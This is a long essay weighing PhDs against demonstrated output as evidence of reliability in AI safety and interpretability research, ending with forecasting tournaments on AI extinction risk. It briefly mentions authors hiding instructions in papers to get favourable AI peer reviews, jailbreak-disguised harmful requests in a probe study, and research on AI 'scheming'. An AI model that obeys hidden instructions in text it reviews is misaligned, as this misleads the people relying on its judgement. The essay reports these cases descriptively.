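An invented example shows how much each kind of evidence could matter. Suppose that 10,000 people write about a technical question and 1,000 of them are reliable on it. Of the reliable people, 80% have a PhD and 30% have strong output, such as a result that others have reproduced. Of the unreliable people, 20% have a PhD and 1% have strong output. Suppose also that within each group, people with and without a PhD are equally likely to have strong output.

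| | Reliable | Unreliable | Chance of being reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD and strong output | 240 | 18 | 93% |
| Strong output only | 60 | 72 | 45% |
| PhD only | 560 | 1,782 | 24% |
| Neither | 140 | 7,128 | 2% |

For example, 80% of 1,000 reliable people have a PhD, and 30% of those 800 have strong output, which makes 240 people. The same steps give 18 unreliable people with a PhD and strong output, so 240 of the 258 people with both, or 93%, are reliable.

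A quicker way to get the same answers is to multiply odds. The odds that a random writer is reliable are 1 to 9. A PhD is four times as common among reliable people (80% against 20%), so having one multiplies the odds by 4, and lacking one divides them by 4. Strong output is 30 times as common among reliable people, so it multiplies the odds by 30. For somebody with strong output and no PhD,

1/9 × 1/4 × 30 = 0.83

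or 5 to 6, which is 45%.

In this example, someone with strong output and no PhD is nearly twice as likely to be reliable as someone with a PhD and no strong output. A reader who looked only at degrees would put the chance of being reliable at 31% for anyone with a PhD and under 3% for anyone without. Those estimates are reasonable for a reader who knows nothing else, but relying on them would mean ignoring 132 people without PhDs who are more likely to be reliable than the average PhD holder.

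The example also shows why the success of Olah and Radford does little to make a self-taught writer without strong output more credible. They belong to the group with strong output and no PhD, while the writer belongs to the group with neither. That second group contains more than twice as many reliable people as the first, 140 compared with 60, but a reader can't tell them apart from the more than 7,000 others in it.

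Examples could help indirectly if a proper count showed that reliable people without PhDs were more common than expected, but the effect would be small. If 40% of reliable people lacked a PhD instead of 20%, the chance that someone with neither sign is reliable would rise from 2% to about 4%.

### Outweighing and screening off

In the example, strong output outweighs a missing PhD, but the PhD is still informative. Among people with strong output, those with a PhD have a 93% chance of being reliable, while those without one have only a 45% chance. Defenders of self-taught writers often want the stronger conclusion that the work "screens off" the degree, meaning that the degree adds no information once you have seen the work.

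Yudkowsky, who has an obvious stake in the matter, argued for a version of this in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He used the example of a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is running, the chance is 90% whether or not it is night, because night only mattered by making the sprinkler more likely to be on.

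Yudkowsky thinks experts' opinions work in the same way. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts tend to notice good arguments, so an expert's agreement is a sign that a good argument exists. A reader who has the whole argument no longer needs the sign:

P(true | argument, expert's opinion) = P(true | argument)

He said this holds only if the reader knows enough to follow the argument, which otherwise sounds impressive but tells them nothing. He also conceded that screening off is never quite complete in practice. An established expert is more likely to know of evidence on the other side, and some steps in an argument are hard to judge without decades of experience. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, an eminent authority on it, than to the same statement from himself. But when he found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's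 books, he relied on the algebra rather than on Jaynes's authority.

The better a reader can check a claim, the less they learn from also knowing whether the person making it has a degree. Suppose, as before, that 60 of every 100 technical claims by people with doctorates are true, compared with 20 of every 100 by people without. The reader applies a test that every true claim passes, but some false claims pass too.

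| Share of false claims that pass | Claims by PhDs that pass and are true | Claims by others that pass and are true |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (a useless test) | 60% | 20% |
| 5% | 97% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

A researcher's degree is still worth knowing about after a fairly good test of their work, but it makes almost no difference after an excellent one. Deleting a frequency from Nanda's addition network is close to an excellent test, at least for the claim that the network uses that frequency.

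That table is about claims, whereas the example of the 10,000 writers was about people. You can confirm someone's result and still be unsure whether to trust the next thing they say. A degree is therefore more likely to stay informative when you are deciding whom to trust.

A degree can still become uninformative once you can see the work, if people with PhDs get enough help. A doctoral student has a supervisor, co-authors and often a university's computers, so an unreliable person with a PhD may find it much easier to build an impressive list of papers than an unreliable person working alone. Suppose that 4% of unreliable people with PhDs have strong output, compared with 0.25% of unreliable people without them. The rate for all unreliable people is still 1%. The group with a PhD and strong output then contains 240 reliable people and 72 unreliable ones, and the group with strong output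 but no PhD contains 60 and 18. In both groups 77% of people are reliable, so a reader who has seen the output learns nothing from the degree.

A sixteenfold difference would exactly cancel the degree. If the difference is smaller, the PhD would still be evidence in its holder's favor, and if it is larger, the reader should prefer the person who did the work without one. Nobody seems to have measured the actual difference.

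### Readers who can't judge the work

Most people who come across a claim about AI risk can't test it at all. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a person in that position could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
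- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A degree is a form of expert opinion about someone's competence. Goldman argues that established researchers award a degree when they are satisfied that a student has mastered the methods they think essential and accepts what they regard as the basic facts. So a degree is only as trustworthy as the people who grant it, and if a whole field shares a mistake, its graduates probably will too.

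Novices have trouble judging an expert's arguments because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only other specialists can tell whether they are true. A novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman counts this as modest evidence of expertise. He warns against being impressed by speed and polish, which practised debaters and well-coached witnesses also have. In 2024 a commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* complained that popular cranks usually explain themselves better than experts do, and that audiences overrate their own ability to follow a technical argument.

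Counting the experts who endorse a claim is only useful if they think independently. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true than if it is false. One endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4, and two independent endorsements multiply them by 16. But if the second person simply repeats whatever the first says, the multiplier stays at 4. Goldman's rule is that a second opinion adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first expert when that expert is right than when that expert is wrong. This is a reason to be careful about counting Yudkowsky's followers, and equally careful about counting researchers who all learned the same assumptions from the same few professors.

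To show how much interests can matter, Goldman cited a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. In it, 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Presumably most of the researchers in both groups had suitable degrees, so checking their degrees would not have revealed the difference.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of expertise. Someone living in 2001 could not check a forecast of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day could. A person who is repeatedly right about such things must know something, whether or not they have a degree. If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be around to check it, so readers have to rely on smaller predictions that come due earlier.

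The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argued that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web could assess scientists' testimony, and used global warming as her example. She proposed looking at expertise, honesty, responsibility and consensus.

Anderson ranks expertise in eight steps. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a bachelor's degree in science or a professional degree in a distant applied field. Next come scientists with a PhD in another field, and above them those whose skills carry over, such as a statistician who checks the statistics in a medical paper. A PhD in the field itself is the fifth step. The top three steps are for people who regularly publish peer-reviewed research in the field, people whose findings other experts build on, and people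 who have led the field and won its major prizes. The descriptions of these three steps don't mention a degree, so Olah would rank well above a typical new PhD in interpretability. A self-taught writer with no degree and no research in the field would be at the bottom.

Anderson's other tests don't involve degrees. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, plagiarism and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Irresponsible experts avoid peer review, refuse to share their data without good reason, announce results to the press before telling their colleagues, or ignore objections. In her example of an ignored objection, someone who denies evolution says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of whale ancestors, and the denier repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that the denier didn't answer the objection.

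Anderson says laypeople should accept what trustworthy experts broadly agree on and suspend judgement where those experts don't yet agree. Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell are both at the top of her scale and disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. On that question, her advice would be to keep an open mind rather than assume there is no danger or pick the writer with the better degree.

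Global warming was a favourable example, because official bodies had already published reviews of the evidence. Finding such reviews for a newer subject, and working out whether a survey of experts asked slanted questions, takes skills that many people don't learn at school. Yudkowsky made an exception for global warming in a comment under his essay. He thought there were so many relevant observations that people would do even worse trying to check the evidence themselves than trying to choose the right authority. If the same is true of AI risk, most of his readers should put less trust in their ability to judge his arguments.

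### Shared work and fame

Even a reader who can judge a paper may not know whom to credit for it, as with the first GPT paper. This matters because a weak researcher can co-author a strong paper. In the example of the 10,000 writers, if 3% of unreliable people had their names on strong work instead of 1%, the chance that someone with strong work and no PhD was reliable would fall from 45% to 22%.

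Fame is an even less reliable guide. Goldman distinguishes real experts from people who only have the reputation, and a reputation can easily go to the wrong person, as when LeCun's laboratory got the credit for Indico's work. Famous work can also be wrong, as *Zoom In* was in its reading of the car feature. Readers who go by citations or press coverage are again trusting other people's opinions, often without knowing whether those people checked anything.

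### What AI assistance does to output as a signal

In July 2025 Nanda told Wiblin that anyone trying to enter a field without using language models was making a mistake. He thought the models were very good at lowering barriers to entry because they performed about as well as a junior person, though they were still poor at expert work. That last point is out of date, since by late 2026 the best models worked at expert level in several fields, including mathematics. His advice on learning from them has aged better. He suggested writing your own summary of a paper and having the model criticise it, rather than asking the model for a summary, or asking it for exercises that test your understanding.

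People who use the models this way learn more, but others can use them to produce work they don't understand. In Spence's terms, an essay or a paper is a sign of ability only if able people find it easier to write. AI makes writing easier for everyone and often helps weaker writers most.

Some of the best measurements of this come from job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short projects. Before language models became common, tailoring an application to the job improved a worker's chances about as much as cutting their price by $26, when most prices were between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to favor tailored applications, because workers who put more effort into applying were more likely to finish the job successfully. After language models spread, a well-tailored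 application no longer predicted success. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers had little else to judge by, because the other details they could see, such as a worker's reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

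In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied what happened on the same site after the AI tool arrived in April 2023. The tool improved the tailoring of weaker writers' cover letters the most. The link between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. It also weakened for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which were which. Employers relied more on workers' reputations instead, and the link between reputation and replies grew 22% stronger. The researchers found no change in overall hiring, pay or job completion, though they studied only the first few months.

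A cover letter is much easier to fake than a working experiment, so the effect on research is probably smaller. But the direction is worrying for people without degrees. To see why, suppose that in the earlier example, AI tools now let 60% of reliable people and 10% of unreliable people produce work that looks strong to an ordinary reader.

| | Chance of being reliable without AI tools | With AI tools |
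|---|---|---|
| PhD and strong-looking output | 93% | 73% |
| Strong-looking output only | 45% | 14% |
| PhD only | 24% | 16% |
| Neither | 2% | 1% |

More people have impressive work to show, but that work is weaker evidence than it was, and a PhD alone becomes slightly better evidence than the work alone. Sensible readers will go back to relying on degrees and reputations, much as the employers on Freelancer.com did. That will also hurt self-taught people who did all their own work. Degrees can become weaker evidence too, because students can use AI to write a thesis, though examiners can question them about it in person.

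*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models the same problem. In the model, people can show their ability through a finished product, which AI can help with, or through evidence that is harder to fake, such as a supervised work trial. Because AI makes a good product easier to imitate, able people have to produce a much better one to stand out, which can take more extra effort than AI saves them. They do better to rely on work trials, but employers can offer only a limited number. The MATS fellowship is essentially a work trial, and it has to turn most applicants away.

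None of this applies to work whose value doesn't depend on what it reveals about its author. A computer-checked proof is the clearest case. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Anyone can rerun the program, and it applies the same rules to every proof, so nobody has to trust the author. Once the proof has been checked, a degree tells you practically nothing more about whether the theorem is true. The same is largely true of Jordan's optimiser, because any competitor in the speedrun can time it.

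Someone still has to check that the formal statement of the theorem matches the claim in plain English and doesn't rely on an extra assumption. That takes some training, though far less than reading the whole proof. A correct proof no longer shows that its author is a good mathematician, since a language model may have written it. And the program checks only the reasoning, so an argument that AI will escape human control could pass and still start from a false premise about how people will build AI.

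## Does skipping academic training leave faults in the work?

Rerunning an experiment can show whether the result holds up, but not whether somebody else had the idea ten years earlier or whether a method that needs far fewer resources works just as well. A good doctorate is supposed to prevent both problems. The supervisor points the student to older papers and asks what the new method has to beat, and the student then faces examiners and anonymous reviewers who have no reason to be kind. Someone who learns from blog posts and friendly colleagues could miss this guidance and criticism and still publish reproducible results.

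Several academics think this has happened in interpretability, and they give examples.

### Old ideas under new names

In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two groups of researchers who study the insides of language models. The older group comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Its members were publishing analyses of neural networks by 2016, started their own workshop in 2018 and got a track at the field's main conference in 2020.

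The newer group formed around Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" while working on image networks. At the time, most interpretability research on images consisted of highlighting the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer, so reading the weights was a real change. But in 2021 Olah's group moved to language models, where academics had already spent five years studying neurons and attention.

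Newcomers often knew little of this work. Popular guides for beginners tend to start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. Nanda's guide credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the answer. Two other teams had used it in 2020. People without doctorates also contributed to the older literature, including Radford, with his 2017 paper on the neuron that tracked favourable reviews.

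Stephen Casper made a similar complaint in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of twelve posts from 2023. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced him as a doctoral student at MIT, but the posts appeared on AI safety researchers' own forums.

| Idea in AI safety research | Earlier research that Casper thinks covers similar ground |
|---|---|
| Superposition, and neurons that respond to several unrelated things | "Entanglement", a term from 2012; a 2016 paper on word meanings even used the words "polysemous" and "superposition" |
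| Making neurons compete so that each is easier to interpret | Lateral inhibition, which a famous image network used in 2012 |
| Working out the algorithm a network has learned | Program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, which has its own textbooks |
| Detecting dishonest answers from a model's activations | Probing, a standard academic technique |

Some of these charges are more damaging than others. Readers of the posts objected that calling mechanistic interpretability a reinvention of program synthesis was too strong. Casper's point about superposition is better supported, since *Zoom In* mentioned entanglement without citing any of the research on it. Casper acknowledged that *Toy Models of Superposition*, published two years later, discussed earlier work much more thoroughly. The toy experiments are also no less valuable because the problem had an older name.

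Not having read an older paper is more serious when it leads someone to a wrong conclusion. Casper describes how this could happen. Researchers sometimes find a small part of a network that can do a task by itself, and infer that the whole network does the task that way. But in 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues took untrained networks with random weights and removed the connections that hurt performance on a task. What remained could do the task. So a part that works alone may have been created by cutting away the rest, and a researcher who knows this will run a further test.

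### Who makes these mistakes?

Many of the people accused of ignoring earlier work have doctorates. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the NLP group's workshop, complained that a new paper on reading and controlling language models had overlooked about five years of relevant research, including direct precedents. Dan Hendrycks, who has a doctorate from Berkeley, co-wrote that paper. Casper's list includes a method for detecting dishonest answers by Collin Burns, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and three colleagues, two of them professors there. Their paper passed peer review at ICLR. Goh, who has a doctorate, co-wrote *Zoom In*.

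Saphra and Wiegreffe don't sort researchers by degree either. They count a paper as part of the mechanistic group if its lead authors entered the field through that group or the AI alignment community, and as part of the older group if its lead authors have close ties to NLP interpretability. Jacob Andreas, an MIT professor they cite, said that the distinction seemed to be mainly about the authors' social network.

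A doctorate might still make such mistakes less common. Casper had often heard people in AI safety advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. That advice probably does more harm to someone with no supervisor to contradict it.

But publishing habits could explain the same pattern. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI alignment argued against publishing because it might help others build dangerous AI faster.

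An invented example shows how easily a critic could confuse the two explanations. Suppose that 80% of peer-reviewed papers and 40% of forum posts deal properly with earlier research, whoever writes them. People with PhDs put 90% of their work through peer review, and people without them put 30% of theirs through. The share of work that deals properly with earlier research is then

with a PhD: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%

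without a PhD: 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%

In this example, the gap is 24 percentage points, although the doctorate affects only where people publish. Somebody without a PhD could close it by submitting to the same conferences.

To separate the two, a study would have to compare work by authors with and without doctorates on similar topics and in similar venues, and hide the authors' names from the people checking for faults. Neither Casper nor Saphra and Wiegreffe attempted this.

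Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how AI safety sustains itself as a community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024). They examined four of its activities (web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions) and concluded that community-building and research reinforce each other. Their opening example is a student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, chooses a career in AI safety, and ends up building language models at a company while still reading research on the same forums. Such a person may seldom meet a well-informed critic.

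This is a reasonable worry, but Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth rather than compare it with others, so they can't show that its members make more mistakes than academics do. The student in their example could also get a PhD without leaving the community. The editors of the same special issue, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, are no less critical of mainstream computer science. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes their view that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what its publications can contain.

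A close-knit group of researchers can fool itself even if its members have doctorates. Celia Ford's Transformer article, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, cites researchers who fear that studies of "scheming" by AI systems are repeating mistakes scientists made about fifty years ago when they tried to teach language to apes. They worry that a small set of overlapping authors, who already expect very powerful AI soon, will be too quick to see sinister intentions in what a model does. The best-known ape researchers were academics with doctorates, and they still read more into their subjects' behaviour than the evidence supported.

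### The case of sparse autoencoders

The critics' complaint about missing comparisons is easiest to test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These networks rewrite a model's activations as a longer list of features, and researchers hoped that each feature would stand for one idea the model uses.

Nobody knows which ideas a language model uses, so researchers judged SAEs by indirect measures, such as how accurately an SAE could rebuild the activations from its list. Academics had already run into this problem with probes, simple classifiers that try to detect a property of a text from a model's activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many early probes seemed to find more information in random numbers than in a trained model because they lacked proper controls. After that, careful researchers would compare a probe's results with those it got from something random.

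Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They kept some parts of an SAE at or close to random values and trained the rest. If the usual measures could identify an SAE that had found real features, the partly random ones should have scored much worse.

| Measure (higher is better) | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
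| How well it rebuilds the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How easily its features can be described | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few features detect a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely it can edit what the model does | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The team also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. Three of the four kinds of SAE they tried accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the features. So high scores on these measures are weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses. The results don't show that SAE features are meaningless, since the partly random versions still learned a good deal.

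I expect a defender of academic training to cite this as the best evidence, because anyone who knew the history of probing had reason to ask for such a check years earlier.

 Earlier SAE papers had included some comparisons with random features, but not this one.

But the academics who taught that lesson had learned it from their own mistakes. The same happened with the methods that highlight pixels. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular ones produced much the same picture after the network's weights were randomized.

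Weak comparisons are common elsewhere in academic machine learning. Jordan's complaint about carelessly tuned competing methods was mostly about published research. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 18 recent methods for recommending products or films, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and fairly simple methods often beat six of those.

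### How the field downgraded its own method

Mechanistic researchers had tested SAEs in a different way a year before Korznikov's team did. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs helped with a practical task. Engels is the doctoral student whom Nanda persuaded to leave early. Nanda was also a co-author, as was Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist with a doctorate.

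The team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they picked whichever method did best on one set of examples, then scored it on a fresh set. They did this once with five ordinary methods and again with SAE probes added. This procedure prevents a team from winning by luck, which often happens when it tries dozens of SAEs and reports whichever gets the best final score.

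With plenty of training data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAEs made the average score slightly worse. SAEs didn't help when data was scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. When some training labels were wrong, or the test examples differed from the training ones, logistic regression, a statistical method much older than SAEs, did better on average. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had suggested that SAEs could also reveal flaws in a dataset, but the team got similar results after improving simpler methods.

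The same researchers had published a more hopeful post a few months earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that their results were "now substantially more negative". They released their code, and Kantamneni and colleagues published the paper in 2025 at ICML, a leading peer-reviewed conference.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion that spring. They tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training). An ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

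The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the whole field had invested too much in it. The team had itself made a large investment, since training Gemma Scope, its own set of SAEs, had taken more than a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3. It still saw some use in SAEs. They had helped the team notice, for instance, that harmful and harmless prompts in its data differed in formatting, which a probe could exploit.

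The episode reflects better on the people who ran these tests than on the field's habits. Researchers elsewhere had also published negative results, and at least one academic had warned in August 2024 that SAEs had no record of practical success to justify so much attention. But opinion seems to have shifted mainly after prominent insiders agreed.

The 113 tasks have since become a public test for new SAEs. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a design that beat older SAEs clearly on one standard benchmark but only marginally on these tasks. Other researchers still find SAEs useful, and Anthropic published notes on a new variant in June 2026.

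### Would peer review have caught the faults?

Reviewers can only ask for a comparison if they think of it. ICLR accepted an early paper by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues on SAEs for language models. The paper relied partly on automated scores for how easily features could be described. Korznikov's team later found that such scores barely distinguish ordinary SAEs from partly random ones.

Reviewers at general machine learning conferences are less likely than those at specialist NLP venues to recognise an idea from an old NLP paper. By 2024 mechanistic researchers were submitting more papers to the general conferences, but they still mostly avoided the NLP venues, as Nanda conceded on a panel that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite.

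Peer review in computer science has other problems. According to Transformer, overworked academics increasingly have ChatGPT write their reviews. ICML has condemned this and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get favourable AI reviews. Peer review is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, compared with three years in other fields.

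Forums give faster but less reliable feedback. The founders of the new Alignment Journal call feedback on informally published work "extremely uneven" and say that only the most popular work regularly gets deep scrutiny from experts. An unknown beginner's flawed post may get no informed criticism, though an equally flawed post by Nanda probably would.

By the summer of 2026 the Alignment Journal had a board made up mostly of academics and was inviting its first submissions. It plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. One reviewer will also write a public summary of each accepted paper, covering its weaknesses and its relation to earlier work. The journal welcomes refutations of published results. It will reject interpretability papers that only report what the researchers found in a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish, so *Zoom In* might not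 have qualified.

The two groups have also begun to write together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a peer-reviewed survey of the field's unsolved problems, has authors from universities, companies and non-profit organisations. They include Casper and Atticus Geiger, who led one of the teams that used activation patching in 2020. A self-taught researcher who works with people like them can learn about the older literature without enrolling in a doctorate.

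## Does skill at building or studying models carry over to judging catastrophic risk?

A self-taught researcher who knows the older literature, runs every control and works out exactly how a network does some task has shown competence at interpretability. Whether AI will kill everyone is a different kind of question, because it depends on how quickly companies will build more capable systems, what goals those systems will have, whether they could overpower people who control armies and power stations, and whether governments would step in first. Much of that is strategy, economics and politics, and there are no past cases on which to base an estimate.

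A critic can therefore agree with Olah's admirers about his ability and still ask why that ability should make anyone's forecast of catastrophe, including his own, more believable.

### Doing the work and discussing it

The Cardiff University sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise in a 2002 paper and their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*. People with contributory expertise can do a field's work well enough to add to it. People with interactional expertise can't do the work, but they can discuss it competently with those who do.

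Harry Collins had spent decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves. In 2006 Nature reported a test in which he and one of these physicists answered the same technical questions, and nine others in the field tried to pick out the physicist. Seven couldn't tell, and two chose Collins.

Collins and Evans think people acquire interactional expertise by talking to specialists for a long time, because much of what specialists know is never written down. Someone who only reads the papers may not know which ones the field stopped taking seriously years ago. So a self-taught writer who has argued with machine learning researchers for years may have interactional expertise without a degree, while one who has only read alone probably doesn't have it.

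Olah and Nanda have contributory expertise in interpretability, and Radford and Jordan have it in training models. It is unclear whether anybody has it in forecasting catastrophe, because people usually become good at a task by doing it many times and seeing the results, and forecasters of catastrophe have had little chance to do that. Judging AI risk well may depend more on being able to talk to specialists in several fields than on being able to do specialist work in one field.

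### Experts outside their field

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could cure colds and treat serious diseases. Medical researchers tested the doses and found that they did neither. Pauling is the first example in Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), a philosophy paper about experts who make judgements in fields where they lack competence. Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence, and enough skill at interpreting it, to answer the field's questions reliably. He treats credentials as a separate matter of social standing.

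Trespassing is easy to miss when a question needs evidence or skills from several fields, which Ballantyne calls a hybridized question. What killed the dinosaurs is one, because it involves geology, climatology and oceanography as well as the study of fossils. Whether AI will cause human extinction is surely another. Ballantyne argues that experts who realise they lack another field's evidence or skills should become less confident, unless they have one of three defences:

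- the other field has nothing relevant to offer
- their own evidence already settles the question
- their skills carry over

Anyone who treats Olah's research as a sign of good judgement about extinction needs the third defence. Skills do sometimes carry over. In a 1941 experiment, boys shot at an underwater target, which looked displaced because water bends light. When the experimenters changed the depth, boys who had learned why this happens adjusted faster than boys who hadn't. But the new task depended on the same principle as the old one. In another study, researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number, because adding had worked on similar-looking problems.

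People also find it hard to tell whether their own skills have carried over. Ballantyne compares them to a classical pianist who claims to play jazz without having studied it, and says we should believe the pianist only after hearing them play jazz.

This applies equally to professors of machine learning. A professor who spends twenty years improving image classifiers learns no more about arms races or regulation from that work than Olah learned from his research, and a doctorate in machine learning doesn't cover those subjects either. A critic who rejects Olah as evidence on these grounds can't cite an eminent professor's opinion that there is nothing to fear.

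Ballantyne has no objection to experts investigating questions outside their fields, and he allows conditional claims, in which an expert says what follows if another field turns out to be right about something. An interpretability researcher could say, for example, that if companies deploy systems of a certain kind, nobody will be able to verify those systems' goals. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided that trespassers know how and to whom they should defer. Ballantyne advises experts never to trespass without having someone from the other field test their answer.

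That advice is hard to follow for the risk of human extinction from AI. Pauling could have listened to doctors who had run trials, but no field has comparable evidence about human extinction. The closest thing to a relevant skill may be a proven ability to predict other events.

### Specialists and trained forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two kinds of skill in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts, chosen for their publications and work history, and 80 superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. Participants forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams. They could earn money for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

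These were the median estimates for the period up to 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists' estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. In four months of discussion, neither group changed the other's estimate much.

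There are reasons to be wary of both groups. According to the discussion under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts also dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. The superforecasters had shown their skill on short-term questions, and that skill, too, may not carry over to predictions about the year 2100.

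Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. That suggests a person's general outlook affects the answer, whatever they know about AI. The wording of the question also affects it. In a related survey of the public, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. The effect is probably smaller among people who work with probabilities, but how much smaller is unknown.

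By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the institute reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Every group had underestimated AI, the superforecasters the most. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
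| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times as much probability. All four depended on language models improving quickly, so this is closer to one success than four. Multiplying the ratios together would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent tests.

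It is still some evidence that knowing a field helps people predict what will happen in it. But how fast AI improves is only one part of the argument about extinction. Across all the resolved questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting no change. Participants' accuracy was also unrelated to how much long-term risk they saw. The tournament therefore gives no good reason yet to prefer either estimate, 3% or 0.38%, though more questions resolve in 2030.

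In a smaller follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

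### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. The results are in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the best-known survey of the field. One question was how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently powerless. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

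Some respondents, chosen at random, answered a narrower version about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans being unable to control AI. Their median was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question. The two medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because the broader question includes every case the narrower one does. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the figures depend on wording as well as on knowledge.

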